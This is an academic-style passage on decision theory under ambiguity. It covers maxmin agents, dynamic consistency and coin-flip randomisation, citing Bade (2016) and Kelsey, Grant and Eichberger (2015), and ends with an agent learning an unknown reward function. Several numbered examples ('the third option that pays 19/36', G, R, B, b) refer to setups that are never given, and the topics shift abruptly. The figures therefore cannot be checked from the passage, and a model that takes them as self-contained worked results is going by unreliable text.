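In the example with two starting states, an agent that expects u to be 1/2 on average also values the original plan at 1/4. But it values a1, a2 and the coin equally in s1, so it has no reason to flip the coin. If it always plays a1 there, it still expects 1/4 under its prior, but its worst case over all values of u falls to 0.

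Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, shows that this similarity is general. Agents who carry out every plan that was optimal in advance can't be distinguished from Bayesians by their behaviour. Bade therefore proposes a weaker requirement, under which agents keep to optimal plans that involve no randomisation but do not always follow the result of a coin flip. Such an agent would keep to strict alternation but might abandon a plan chosen by a single initial flip. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, likewise find that dynamic consistency makes people indifferent to a coin flipped before the uncertainty is resolved, although they may strictly prefer some coins flipped afterwards.

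Epstein and Schneider point out that a single prior is always enough to justify one plan. A set of priors matters when the same agent faces different problems. With the third option that pays 19/36, the maxmin agent bets on B when G pays 1 and on R when G pays 0, and no single value of b leads an agent to make both choices.

How much an agent with a fixed, unknown reward function loses by using a single prior depends mostly on whether it sees its rewards. If it gives r1 a probability of 0.6 and never sees a reward, it plays a1 in all 100 episodes. It expects a total of 60 but earns nothing under r2. If it sees each reward, it learns the right hypothesis from the first one, and not flipping the coin lowers its guarantee by only half a unit.
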